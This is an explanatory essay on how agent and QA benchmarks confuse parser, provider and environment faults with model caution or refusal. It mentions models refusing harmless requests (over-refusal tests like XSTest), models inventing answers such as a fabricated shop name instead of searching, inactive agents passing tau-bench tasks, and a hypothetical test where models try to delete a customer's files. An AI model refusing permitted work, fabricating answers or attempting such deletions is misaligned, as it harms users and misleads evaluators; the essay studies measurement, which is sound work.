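The method of averaging can matter as much as the server. With the text list alone, Qwen-0.5B scored 34 percent when each instance had equal weight, but 85 percent when Tang and Zheng pooled all the turns. Seven of its eight runs failed within one or two turns, while the eighth repeated valid calls for 41 turns and so accounted for most of the pooled turns. An evaluator counting turns without a valid call would report 66 percent by the first method and 15 percent by the second. With so few instances, the 95 percent interval around the 34 percent runs from 9 to 59, and Tang and Zheng decline to rank the models or draw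 conclusions about model size.

### Forcing a call on every turn

One apparent remedy is constrained decoding, in which the server restricts the model's choice of each token so that the finished output fits a given format. When Tang and Zheng used it to require a call to one of the available tools, each of the nine local models produced a valid call in all eight single-step trials.

Requiring a tool call on every turn caused a different failure in longer runs. The models could not declare the task finished, and the weaker ones went on for 600 to 900 turns. The researchers stopped one Qwen-0.5B run at 869 turns.

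This remedy also makes caution impossible to measure. A model under this constraint cannot wait, decline or stop, so its measured caution will be zero whatever it would otherwise have done. Adding "wait" and "finish" to the permitted tools should restore the choice while keeping the output parseable.

### Different reasons for a count of zero

A count of zero tool calls can also be accurate. In *IntentKV*, Li, Lou and Li (2026) developed a way to reduce the memory that long-running agents need. They tested it on Qwen models and wanted to test it on others. They used BrowseComp-Plus, in which an agent answers research questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. Qwen3-8B made 3.3 tool calls per question on average, but most of the other models made none in short trials. The researchers explain why in an appendix.

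GLM-4-9B scored zero because of a problem in the serving stack. The model wrote structured calls in its own format, but the parser available in SGLang was for GLM-4.5, a later release with a different template, and produced garbage. Li and colleagues estimate that a suitable parser would take 100 to 150 lines of code, plus template changes.

Mistral-Small-3.2-24B's zero appears to be real. The researchers found a fault here too. SGLang labelled tool calls with identifiers in a format that Mistral's software rejected, which crashed the second turn of every run that used a tool. But this fault could only take effect after a first call, and the model still made no calls after they repaired it. The model could use the format, because it produced a well-formed call when they asked it a short factual question outside the benchmark. On the benchmark's long questions it made no calls, even when the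 prompt told it that it must search. The trial used only three questions, but the outputs are unlikely to contain a hidden call because they consisted of apologies and repeated fragments of the answer template.

Li and colleagues call this class of failure "refusal to use tools", which is misleading for some of the models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo answered from memory instead of searching. When the correct answer was a Florentine hat shop's brand from the 1930s, Mistral-Nemo gave an invented name, "Dr. Jane Smith". A missing tool call counts towards conservatism as defined earlier, but inventing an answer without checking is reckless.

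Another zero came from a converted copy of gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI released the model in a compressed number format that the researchers' hardware could not run, so they used a version that other people had converted. This version produced short refusals that broke down into repeated symbols. Li and colleagues attribute this to precision lost in the conversion and draw no conclusion about the original model. A log of these runs would correctly record refusals, but it would be a mistake to attribute them to the model OpenAI released.

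### A category that mixes giving up with unreadable calls

Even a benchmark that classifies its errors can combine these cases. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested how tool-using models cope with faults such as misspelled requests and failing services. In one group of tests, the harness intercepted the model's first tool call and returned an error, such as a timeout. The model passed if it retried with a correct call.

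ToolRL-Clean, a 3-billion-parameter model, failed 808 of these tests. Zhou and colleagues classify 428 of the failures as wrong tool calls and 380, or 47 percent, as omitted calls. They say that in the cases with omitted calls the model gave up, often with a suggestion to try again later.

Their rule for detecting an omitted call is broader than that description. It covers any non-empty output from which the parser extracted no call. Their examples include "I cannot help with this request", which is a refusal, and a message that the tool had timed out, which is closer to giving up. A genuine retry in a format the parser didn't recognize would also count as an omitted call.

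Models write the same call in many ways, and the parser accepts a wide range of them, which should keep the number of unreadable retries down. It tries several styles of code, XML and JSON, including variants that particular models produced, such as a colon where the standard format has an equals sign. Without a count of what the 380 outputs contained, 47 percent is an upper limit on the share of failures that involved giving up.

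After training on deliberately altered tasks, a version of the model failed 702 tests, and omitted calls made up 34.2 percent of those failures, or about 240. Zhou and colleagues infer from the drop in omitted calls that training made the model more persistent. That is probably at least part of the explanation, since wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462 as omitted ones fell. But the same shift would appear if the model had always retried and had only learned to write its retries in a form the parser could read. Reading a sample of the outputs counted as omitted calls from each version would show which explanation is right.

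### The same model from different providers

Evaluators who cannot run a large model usually rent access from an API provider, so the provider chooses the serving stack. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that bugs and instability at the provider are the biggest source of evaluation errors. It also found that the scaffold has a very large effect on tests of agents, especially for weaker models.

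The same model can score very differently depending on the provider. Epoch AI tested the open model GLM-4.6 through 15 providers on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the model scored around 80 percent through Together and Fireworks and below 40 percent through Mancer and AtlasCloud. The causes of errors across providers included rate limits, empty or truncated responses, output limits lower than advertised, and settings that the provider passed on incorrectly.

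GPQA Diamond measures knowledge and reasoning, so this gap is not evidence about caution. In a test of agents, the same faults can leave the structured field empty and end the episode early, because an empty response contains no tool call and a truncated one may break off before the call's closing bracket. The Decoder also mentions that MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, reported a gap of 23 percentage points between its own API implementation and standard interfaces on tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents. MiniMax has a commercial interest in that comparison, and a difference in total score does not show how much of it came from missing calls.

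Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi K2 models, built a test aimed more directly at missing calls. As EvalScope's *K2 verifier* explains, the test sends a fixed set of prompts to a provider and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own API. One measure is schema accuracy, the share of tool calls whose arguments have the required form. Another, trigger similarity, compares the decisions to call a tool at all. If Moonshot's API makes a call on *a* prompts, the provider makes one on *b* prompts, and both do so on *m* of the same prompts, the trigger similarity is

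F1 = 2m / (a + b)

It equals 1 only if the provider calls a tool on exactly the same prompts as Moonshot.

Schema accuracy can be perfect even when trigger similarity is not. In results for Kimi K2 Thinking dated 15 November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists 1,958 replies that ended in a tool call from its own API and 1,703 from Fireworks. Every call from both had the correct form, so schema accuracy was perfect. But Fireworks returned 13 percent fewer calls. Even if every one of them matched a call from Moonshot, trigger similarity could be at most 2 × 1,703 / (1,958 + 1,703), or 93 percent.

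Some of this may be chance, because the test lets the model's wording vary at random. Moonshot's own Turbo service returned 1,984 calls, 26 more than its standard one, which gives a rough idea of ordinary variation, and a shortfall of 255 is much larger. The totals don't show whether the parser lost those calls, the requests failed, or the model answered directly under that provider's settings. But an evaluator who checks only whether the returned calls are valid would not notice the shortfall.

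Moonshot's comparison also treats its own API as correct, which is reasonable for finding faults in other services but would not reveal a fault that Moonshot's API shares with them. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer tried to match Moonshot's results on vLLM by debugging its tool calls. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a later version of the comparison, which adds a test with long outputs to catch memory faults and damage from compressing the weights. Short tests don't reliably expose either problem.

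### When the model may really have skipped its tools

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the model itself may well be responsible for the missing tool calls. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks that require getting information from real online services, for example by searching a database and combining the result with a published paper. The study tested 20 models on 220 tools. OpenAI's o3 Pro passed 44.5 percent of the tasks, and 40.1 percent of its failed runs, or roughly 220 of the 1,000 tasks, contained no tool call. Across all the models, 10.5 percent of failed runs contained no tool call.

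Bandi and colleagues attribute the result to o3 Pro's default policy on when to use tools. Several facts support this explanation. o3 Pro passed 445 tasks that were meant to be unsolvable without tools, so its calls must often have reached the harness. A parser built for the wrong model, as with GLM-4-9B, would have affected nearly every run. Other OpenAI models also had far lower rates, including 3.0 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8.8 percent for GPT-5.2.

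However, the researchers do not report a check for serving faults, and their method of diagnosis could not have found one. A language model read the record of each failed run and had to choose one of 11 explanations. All 11 attribute the failure to the model being tested, and none covers a rejected request, a lost call or an empty response. If the software had dropped a call, the record would have shown no call, and "no tool use" would have been the natural choice. An intermittent fault is therefore still possible. o3 Pro was the slowest of the 20 models, averaging 194 seconds per task, so timeouts would be worth ruling out. The harness also used different connecting software for different providers, and o3 Pro ran at its default reasoning setting while most of the other OpenAI models ran at the highest.

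The benchmark defines "no tool use" as answering from internal knowledge when the task required a tool. Even if the diagnosis is right, the model is relying too heavily on its memory, as Mistral-Nemo did with the hat shop, and is not being cautious in any ordinary sense.

The benchmark has a separate category for early termination, in which the model understood the task but stopped before completing it. This accounted for 41.4 percent of GPT-5.4's failures and 42.8 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, but only 3.6 percent of those of the newer GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 stopped early on about 12 percent of all tasks, and GPT-5.5 on about 1 percent. Many of these runs probably contained successful tool calls before they ended, so a complete parser failure is unlikely. The parser could still have missed a single call. If the fifth call of a run stays in the text field, for example, the harness may treat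 that reply as the final answer, and the model will appear to have abandoned the task. Checking the last reply of each run would show whether it contains the text of a missed call or just an incomplete answer.

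## Answers misread as refusals or abstentions

Many tests require a model to give an answer instead of taking an action. The harness sends a question, extracts an answer from the reply and compares it with the correct one. If the harness finds no answer, it has no passive action to default to, but it still has to record a result. If it records "refused" or "did not answer", a parser failure can look like caution by the model.

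### Five reasons for a missing answer

Suppose a test asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult and offers four options: A) 2 g, B) 4 g, C) 8 g, D) 12 g. The parser accepts only a line with the words "Final answer:" followed by a letter. It would find no answer in any of these outputs.

| What happened | Example output | What a strict parser records | Did the model hold back? |
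|---|---|---|---|
| The model refused | "I can't give advice about doses of medicine." | No answer | Yes |
| The model abstained | "I'm not sure which of these is correct." | No answer | Yes |
| The model answered in another format | "The limit is 4 g, so B is correct." | No answer | No |
| A length limit cut the reply off | "To compare the options, start with a single dose, which" | No answer | Unknown |
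| The provider's content filter blocked the exchange | (empty) | No answer | Unknown |

Evaluations should count refusals and abstentions separately, because someone studying whether models decline harmless requests needs the refusal count, while someone who wants models to admit ignorance may consider abstentions a good result.

A reader can usually recognize a refusal, an abstention or an oddly formatted answer from the text alone, but cut-off and blocked replies are harder to identify. An empty reply could come from a filter, a server fault or a model that used all its allowed tokens on hidden reasoning. Most providers return a status code showing why the output ended, such as a normal finish, the length limit or the filter. A harness that saves only the text loses this information. As the first section noted, filters also differ between providers, so a scorer that counts blocks as refusals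 could report different refusal rates for the same model.

### How a pattern finds an answer

Most automatic scorers look for an answer with a regular expression, a formula that describes a pattern of characters. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The expression matched the words "The final answer is" followed directly by digits.

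This pattern correctly extracts 460 from "The final answer is 460". It extracts nothing from "The final answer is $460", because the dollar sign comes where the pattern requires a digit, and a scorer could mistake this extraction failure for an abstention. It extracts only 1 from "The final answer is 1,200", because the comma ends the run of digits. The scorer then marks the answer wrong, but this matching failure doesn't make the model look cautious.

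GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 43.7 percent of the problems correctly when scored by this pattern, and 75.5 percent when another model, Claude 3 Haiku, read the answers instead. The ranking of the models also changed. By the pattern, Llama-3-8B scored 46.9 percent, ahead of both GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash (25.8 percent). With Haiku reading the answers, it scored 55.7 percent, behind both GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini (69.3 percent). These models are now old, but studies from 2026 report the same problem in newer ones.

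A looser pattern captures more answers but can cause real abstentions to be recorded as wrong answers. For example, if the pattern accepts any text after "Final answer:", it extracts "I don't know" from "Final answer: I don't know", and the scorer marks it wrong because it doesn't match the correct option.

### Failure rates by model and task

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. They ran 36 open models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 standard tests of multiple-choice questions, reading comprehension and mathematics. They told each model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, and used a text pattern to search for that line. The table shows the percentage of outputs in which the pattern found no answer, for some of the models and tests. ARC-Easy and GPQA are multiple-choice science tests, at school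 and postgraduate level respectively. SQuAD-v2 tests reading comprehension, and MATH contains harder mathematics than GSM8K.

| Model | ARC-Easy | GPQA | SQuAD-v2 | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 98.7 | 83.0 | 38.6 | 6.3 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.3 | 25.2 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.3 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.0 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
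| OLMo-3 32B | 0.0 | 51.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 15.8 |

Larger models usually follow the format better, but Llama-3 70B failed to follow it on MATH five times as often as the 8B version. The 70B model almost never failed on ARC-Easy and SQuAD-v2, so it could follow the formatting instruction. A harness that passes a quick check on one benchmark may still fail badly on another.

Most of the Llama-3 70B outputs on MATH from which the extraction pattern failed to get an answer were correct. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had a large model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, label every output as correct or incorrect, and used those labels to calculate how much failed extractions lowered measured accuracy. For Llama-3 70B on MATH, the drop was 71.5 percentage points. Extraction failed on 92.1 percent of the outputs, so about 78 percent of those outputs were correct.

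On other tests, failed matching lowered scores more than failed extraction did. On the reading comprehension tests, the pattern found an answer in nearly every output from Gemma-3 27B, yet the model's score was 28.7 points too low. The answers were often too wordy to match the reference. On multiple-choice tests, Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points, only 0.5 of them to failed extraction, and dropped about 18 places among the 36 models.

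### When an unread answer becomes apparent caution

All of these figures measure accuracy. They would misrepresent a model's caution only if the scorer counted answers the parser couldn't read as abstentions or refusals. The failure rates in the table would then become abstention rates, and Llama-3 70B would appear to decline 92 percent of MATH problems.

The drop in accuracy understates this error, because an unread wrong answer doesn't lower accuracy but still adds to the count of abstentions. On ARC-Easy, the pattern failed to extract an answer from 98.7 percent of EuroLLM 1.7B's outputs, yet this lowered the model's score by only 28.4 points. Most questions in that test have four options, so the model was probably doing little better than guessing. A scorer that treated unread answers as abstentions would wrongly show it declining nearly every question.

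The results for OLMo-3 32B are more misleading because its failure rate rose with difficulty, which could be mistaken for good judgement about when to abstain. The rate was zero on ARC-Easy, 0.3 percent on the harder ARC-Challenge, 1.6 percent on the general knowledge test MMLU, 17.4 percent on its more difficult successor MMLU-Pro, and 51.1 percent on GPQA. Nemotron found correct answers in unread GPQA outputs that made up 22.3 of the 51.1 percentage points, so at least 44 percent of the apparent abstentions on that test were correct answers.

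Length limits may explain part of this result. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens per answer (a token is a word or part of a word), and harder questions tend to need longer reasoning. Their failure rate counts both replies that were too long and replies in the wrong format. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems in their test set, the extraction pattern failed to extract an answer from 15 of Qwen-3 32B's outputs, and only 2 of those contained a correct answer. This is consistent with many of the outputs having been cut off, although some may have been complete but wrong. The status codes would show which ones were cut off.

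The output format a harness requires can also affect how often answers fail to parse. Tam and colleagues asked models to choose a diagnosis from 49 diseases and write it in one of several data formats. Claude 3 Haiku's output failed to parse 0.09 percent of the time in JSON and 86.66 percent of the time in YAML, a similar format that relies on indentation. On GSM8K the pattern reversed, with failures of 60.07 percent in JSON and none in YAML. If a scorer counted parse failures as abstentions, Haiku would look far too cautious about diagnosing patients in YAML but not in JSON.

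Stricter instructions are not a reliable fix. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also told models to write only the final line, with no reasoning before it. Average accuracy on GSM8K, with a model judging the answers, fell from 73.6 to 43.1 percent because the models could not work through the problem first.

### Scoring rules that hide a real refusal

Scoring rules for unread answers can also hide refusals. According to Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, standard multiple-choice protocols select a random option when they cannot extract an answer. If a model refuses 40 questions with four options each, this rule gives it about 10 correct answers, 30 wrong ones and no refusals. A rule that counts every unread answer as a refusal would give the same model a high refusal rate.

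Nowak and colleagues instead replace the letters A to D with identical dashes, ask the model to write out its chosen option in full, and use a second model to find the option closest in meaning to what it wrote. This is meant to stop models from exploiting the order and labels of the options. Across several tests, accuracy varied about a third as much when the options were reordered as it did without the method. The method also matches paraphrases that a pattern would miss. However, it always selects the closest option, so it would assign even "I'm not sure" to one of them. A minimum similarity, below which the scorer records no choice, would allow for abstentions.

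Some evaluators append each option to the question in turn, calculate the probability the model assigns to each version, and count the most probable as its answer. This leaves no written reply to misread, but it also prevents the model from abstaining. The method also affects measured ability. In a comparison by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, average accuracy on MMLU was 39.9 percent with this method and 62.0 percent when the models wrote out their answers.

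### Detecting refusals by phrase

Tests of whether models refuse too much often have no correct answer to compare replies against, so a simple scorer searches each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "as an AI". If it finds one, it records a refusal.

Phrase matching can mistake answers for refusals and refusals for answers. Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen Python process. One model replies, "I'm sorry your script has frozen. Find its process number and end it with the kill command." The scorer finds "I'm sorry" and records a refusal, although the model has answered the question. Another model replies, "This is something to take up with your system administrator." That is a refusal, but it contains none of the listed phrases, so the scorer records an answer.

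The effect on the refusal rate depends on how often the model really refuses. Let r be the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the phrases catch, and e the share of other replies that they wrongly flag. The recorded rate is

r′ = rs + (1 − r)e

Suppose, for illustration, that the list catches 80 percent of refusals and wrongly flags 5 percent of other replies. A model that refuses 2 percent of harmless requests will have a recorded refusal rate of 6.5 percent, and three quarters of those recorded refusals will be false. If the same model refuses 90 percent of dangerous requests, its recorded refusal rate for them will be 72.5 percent. The model will look overcautious with harmless requests and lax with dangerous ones, even though the list's error rates are the same for both.

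Misreading answers as refusals matters for tests such as XSTest, a 2023 set of 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. A well-behaved model refuses few of the safe prompts, so even a small rate of misread answers can account for most of the refusals counted. XSTest also labels partial refusals separately, where the model gives some help and withholds the rest, but a list of refusal phrases can only sort these replies into refusals or answers.

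An evaluator who has people label a sample of replies can estimate s and e and correct the recorded rate:

r = (r′ − e) / (s − e)

With the figures above, the formula corrects a recorded rate of 6.5 percent to the true 2 percent. But the correction needs separate estimates for each model and type of request, because models decline in different words. If one model often begins answers with sympathy and another refuses politely without apologizing, a single list will exaggerate the difference between them or reverse it. When refusals are rare, a small error in e can also cause a large relative error in the result. If the true false-alarm rate in this example were 6 percent instead of 5, the recorded rate would be about 7.5 percent, and the formula, still using 5 percent, would give a refusal rate of 3.3 percent instead of 2.

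### Using a model as the reader

The usual alternative to patterns and phrase lists is a model judge, a language model that reads the output and labels it. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, compares judges with patterns and people. It covers three models' answers to 100 questions from each of four tests. A human annotator checked all 1,200 answers against the reference. The researchers also scored the answers with a pattern and with a panel of three large models, whose verdicts they averaged. The table gives the percentage of answers each method marked correct on three of the tests.

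| Test | Model | Pattern | Model judges | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.3-70B | 84 | 88.7 | 89 |
| MMLU | Qwen-3-32B | 79 | 84 | 85 |
| MMLU | Gemma-3-27B | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.3-70B | 56 | 66.3 | 66 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen-3-32B | 59 | 73.7 | 73 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma-3-27B | 59 | 61 | 59 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.3-70B | 57 | 92.3 | 92 |
| GSM8K | Qwen-3-32B | 59 | 90 | 90 |
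| GSM8K | Gemma-3-27B | 82 | 93 | 93 |

The judges' scores were within two points of the human's in every row, while the pattern's were up to 35 points too low. On MMLU, Gemma scored one point higher than Qwen under the pattern but five points lower under the human's grading. With only 100 questions, a five-point lead could be due to chance, but Qwen also led by 84.0 to 80.4 percent in the report's main results, which were scored by the same panel of judges. The pattern reversed the order largely because Gemma followed the required format more closely. The distortion was larger on MMLU-Pro, where the pattern gave the two models the same score and the human found a 14-point gap.

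Model judges may favour models related to them. The *EuroLLM-22B* panel included a larger Qwen-3 model, so it could have scored Qwen-3-32B too high. Averaged over the four tests, the panel scored Qwen 0.4 points higher than the human did and Gemma 0.6 points higher, although no Gemma model was on the panel. These differences show no sign of favouritism, but the samples are too small to rule out a slight bias.

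The choice of judge matters a great deal. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared several ways of reading answers against Nemotron's labels. On GSM8K, Qwen-3 14B matched the labels 99.0 percent of the time and the pattern matched them 94.4 percent of the time. JudgeLM 33B, which was trained specifically for judging, matched them only 44.3 percent of the time. JudgeLM scores answers from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted anything above 5 as correct, so this conversion may partly explain the low agreement. On MMLU, the smallest Qwen-3 judge matched the labels 50.2 percent of the time, about the same as a coin toss.

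These comparisons depend on Nemotron's own accuracy. Eleven people labelled 3,212 outputs and agreed with it on 97.5 percent. The most common cause of the 80 or so disagreements was an answer that could fairly be read either way. In 22 percent of the disagreements, Nemotron mislabelled a long answer with several possible conclusions. Plain reading errors by the people accounted for 19 percent, and those by Nemotron for 17 percent.

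Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also give a way to estimate how well a reader would agree with people. If A is the reader's agreement with Nemotron and ρ is Nemotron's agreement with people, the estimate is

A_H = Aρ + (1 − A)(1 − ρ)

With only two labels, a reader agrees with a person when it matches a correct Nemotron label or differs from an incorrect one. The researchers trained a small classifier on about a million of Nemotron's labels, and it agreed with Nemotron on 97.7 percent of the multiple-choice answers. The formula gives 95.3 percent agreement with people for the classifier and 86.9 percent for the pattern. The formula assumes that the classifier's errors are unrelated to Nemotron's, which is doubtful because the classifier learned from Nemotron. But even if the classifier had copied all of Nemotron's mistakes, its agreement with people would be 95.2 percent.

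Averages can hide poor performance on the outputs that matter most. The classifier agreed with Nemotron on 93.5 percent of GPQA answers across all models, but on only 77.7 percent of those from OLMo-3 32B, whose GPQA outputs the pattern failed to read half the time. An evaluator who wants to know whether unread answers were abstentions should therefore test the judge on unread answers rather than on a random sample of all outputs.

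Tam and colleagues' check on their reader has a similar gap. They compared GPT-4-Turbo with people on 300 answers and found 97.7 percent agreement. They then chose Claude 3 Haiku as a cheaper reader because it agreed best with GPT-4-Turbo, with a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Haiku's agreement with people is therefore inferred from two separate comparisons. The rise from 43.7 to 75.5 percent is too large for this gap to explain, but a difference of a few points between models would be less secure.

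High accuracy on these tests also does not show that a judge can recognize caution. *EuroLLM-22B* and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues both asked their judges whether an answer matched the reference, and allowed only "true" or "false". A refusal, an honest "I don't know", a cut-off reply and a wrong answer would all be labeled "false". A judge needs separate labels for an answer, a refusal, a partial refusal, an abstention and an incomplete reply to measure caution, and people have to check a sample of each. The harness should also give the judge the status code, because an empty reply contains no text to judge. A parser has to read the judge's verdict too, so the harness should record an unreadable verdict as a judging failure and not as a refusal by the model under test.

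## Environments and scores that cannot tell restraint from failure

Even when a harness parses an order correctly, the record can mislead. The environment may accept the order without carrying it out, or the scorer may give the same score to a model that held back and one that tried and failed.

### Orders that the environment accepted and ignored

Agent benchmarks usually replace real services with simulated tools, such as a program that cancels bookings in an imitation airline database. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) checked whether such tools' behavior matches the descriptions and messages the agent sees. For most tools, they turned this text into conditions a computer could test, covering what must be true before a call and what must change after it. A program then saved the state of the environment before and after each call and compared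 the two. They confirmed each defect in the source code and tried to trace which task scores depended on the affected data.

They audited 34 tools in four benchmarks and found seven tool defects and one fault in a scorer.

| Benchmark | Tools audited | Faults | Did any verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench (clinical records) | 3 | New records are never written; the scorer trusts the success message | Not tested; no score reads the missing records |
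| tau2-bench (customer service) | 19 | Cancelling a booking does not free its seats; a data top-up works on a suspended phone line | None on reference solutions; the top-up fault changed verdicts on specially built ones |
| AgentDojo (security of tool use) | 7 | An order to stop a payment recurring has no effect; a car rental loses its end time; a Slack invitation ignores the email address | Not tested |
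| MM-ToolSandbox (tools combined with images) | 5 | A payment tool ignores the requested sort order | Not tested; part of the scoring code was unavailable |

In most of these cases, an agent gives a valid order and the environment drops some or all of it. The exception is the phone line, where the tool does something it should have rejected.

MedAgentBench has the most serious fault. When an agent submits a new entry for a patient's record, the harness checks that the data are valid JSON and replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but no code in the benchmark writes the entry. The designers chose this simplification and described it in their paper, but they don't tell the agent. Of the 150 tasks that require an entry, the benchmark scores 60 from the transcript alone. For the other 90, it also checks stored data, but still relies on the transcript as evidence that the agent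 made the entry. The published success rates on these tasks, from 0 to 71.33 percent across 12 models, therefore measure whether the agent sent the right request.

This scorer gives credit for the request, so it does not make active models look passive. But an evaluator who measured activity by comparing the records before and after a run would wrongly conclude that every model had done nothing. The fault could also affect behaviour, because an agent that looked up the record to check its work would find the entry missing and might submit it again or report a failure.

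Bellibatlu and colleagues replayed ten of tau2-bench's reference solutions to see whether the two defects changed any verdicts. None of the ten triggered either defect, so no verdict changed. The researchers then altered the 1,120 reference solutions that include a data top-up, suspending the phone line before the top-up and restoring it afterwards. The benchmark passed all 1,120 with the faulty tool and failed all 1,120 with a repaired tool that refused the top-up. An agent that obeyed the rule and did not top up the suspended line would produce the same final state as the repaired tool, so it would also fail. The researchers built these paths to expose the fault, so the result does not show how often real agents would take them. Similar tests of the booking fault changed no verdicts.

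The audit probably missed other defects. When the researchers planted faults in the tools, their program missed most of them, usually because none of its test calls triggered the fault. They later checked all 25 AgentDojo tools that change something and found that at least five did not behave as described.

A harness can also block valid requests because its approval checks lack information. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service episodes on tau2-bench, some of them with gates, which are checks that must approve a change before the agent makes it. The gates did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the episodes Im traced, the summary given to the gates omitted the order's status and that the customer had proved their identity, so the gates rejected valid requests. As with the rejected share orders, the final state does not show that the agent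 tried to act.

### Why an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of tasks

Tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, scores an agent mainly by the database it leaves behind. The benchmark runs a reference list of actions on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the agent's. It also checks that the agent told the customer any facts the task requires. The score is

R = r_database × r_output

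where each term is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails.

In some tasks the customer asks for something the airline's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes too. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. On the airline tasks it beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which passed 35 percent.

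An agent that scores below 38 percent, the score for doing nothing, may still have helped some customers while harming others. Suppose an agent correctly completes a quarter of the airline tasks that require a change, and makes no forbidden change in half of those that require none. Its score is 0.62 × 25 + 0.38 × 50, or 34.5 percent.

Several well-known models scored below this mark, so making the agents do nothing would have raised their scores. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran 14 models on 50 of the airline tasks, reports 30 percent for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, 20 percent for o3 and 10 percent for DeepSeek R1. Claude Opus 4.1 scored above the mark, at 54 percent.

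Separate scores for the two kinds of task would expose this. *WorkBench* (2024), a test of office tasks, has 690 tasks, of which 122 need no action, for example because the agent should schedule a meeting only if a condition is met, and it isn't. One agent passed 77 percent of these and 2 percent of the tasks that did need an action. Its overall accuracy of 16 percent does not show that nearly all its passes came from tasks where doing nothing was correct.

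Other scorers also reward inaction. WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, has some tasks whose correct answer is "N/A", and Zhu and colleagues found that its model judge accepts an empty reply to them. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined their own ComtradeBench in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. In ComtradeBench, an agent has to collect trade records from an unreliable service. The original scorer checked the format of the submission and the agent's log, but did not compare the records with the correct ones. An empty data file with a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1, and a file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct file.

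Later versions of tau-bench have only partly fixed this. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) compares the scoring rules in two releases of tau2-bench. The October 2025 release still used the database check and the required-output check for airline and retail tasks. The March 2026 release added a model judge to 112 retail tasks but gave it something to check in only 40. The airline tasks kept the old rule. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, records a judge's view of whether the agent followed policy but does not count it in the score.

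The tasks have also changed. Barres, tau2-bench's lead author, dates a release with community-contributed fixes to 18 March 2026, and Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, describes a broad set of such fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. These edits may have changed how many tasks expect no change to the database, so the 38 percent figure should not be applied to later versions. There appears to be no published rerun of the do-nothing agent that would give the current figure. The agent would still pass any airline task that expects no change to the database and requires no particular fact in the reply.

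One improvement, shown in Im's study, is to compare whether a task called for a database change with whether the agent made one, which gives four possible results.

| | Agent made a change | Agent made no change |
|---|---|---|
| Task called for a change | Correct action | Missed action |
| Task called for no change | Premature commitment | Correct refusal |

An agent that did nothing would be easy to detect, because it would record a missed action on every task that required a change. On the remaining tasks, both this agent and a crashed run would still be labeled "correct refusal" without having refused anything. The label means only that no change occurred, and only the transcript can show whether the agent refused.

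A model that reads the transcript cannot safely do all the scoring. Human annotators found 11 forbidden changes in a sample of 120 of Im's episodes, and the standard judge passed 10 or 11 of the 11, depending on how much information it had. A stronger judge passed 6. Given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but failed most of the correct episodes. Checking the database is a more reliable way to establish what changed, but the transcript is needed to establish what the agent tried to do.

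### When a clumsy model looks safe

In a safety test, an evaluator typically gives an agent an opportunity or an instruction to do harm and counts how often harm results. If the test counts every other outcome as safe, the model's safety score improves when the agent issues a harmful order that fails to parse or that the environment drops.

Two hypothetical models are each tested in 100 scenarios where they could delete a customer's files, and each tries to 60 times. Model A makes formatting errors in 5 percent of its commands and Model B in 40 percent. Model B also names the wrong file more often, so a larger share of its readable commands delete nothing that matters.

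| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to delete the files | 60 | 60 |
| Harness executed the order | 57 | 36 |
| Customer's files were deleted | 54 | 27 |
| Recorded as safe | 46 | 73 |

Both models left the files alone in 40 scenarios each, but a test that counts only deleted files would make Model B look half as dangerous. The other 33 of Model B's "safe" results are failed attempts to do harm. If a software update fixed its formatting errors and the same share of its executed orders hit the right files, its harm rate would rise from 27 to 45 percent with no change in what it attempted.

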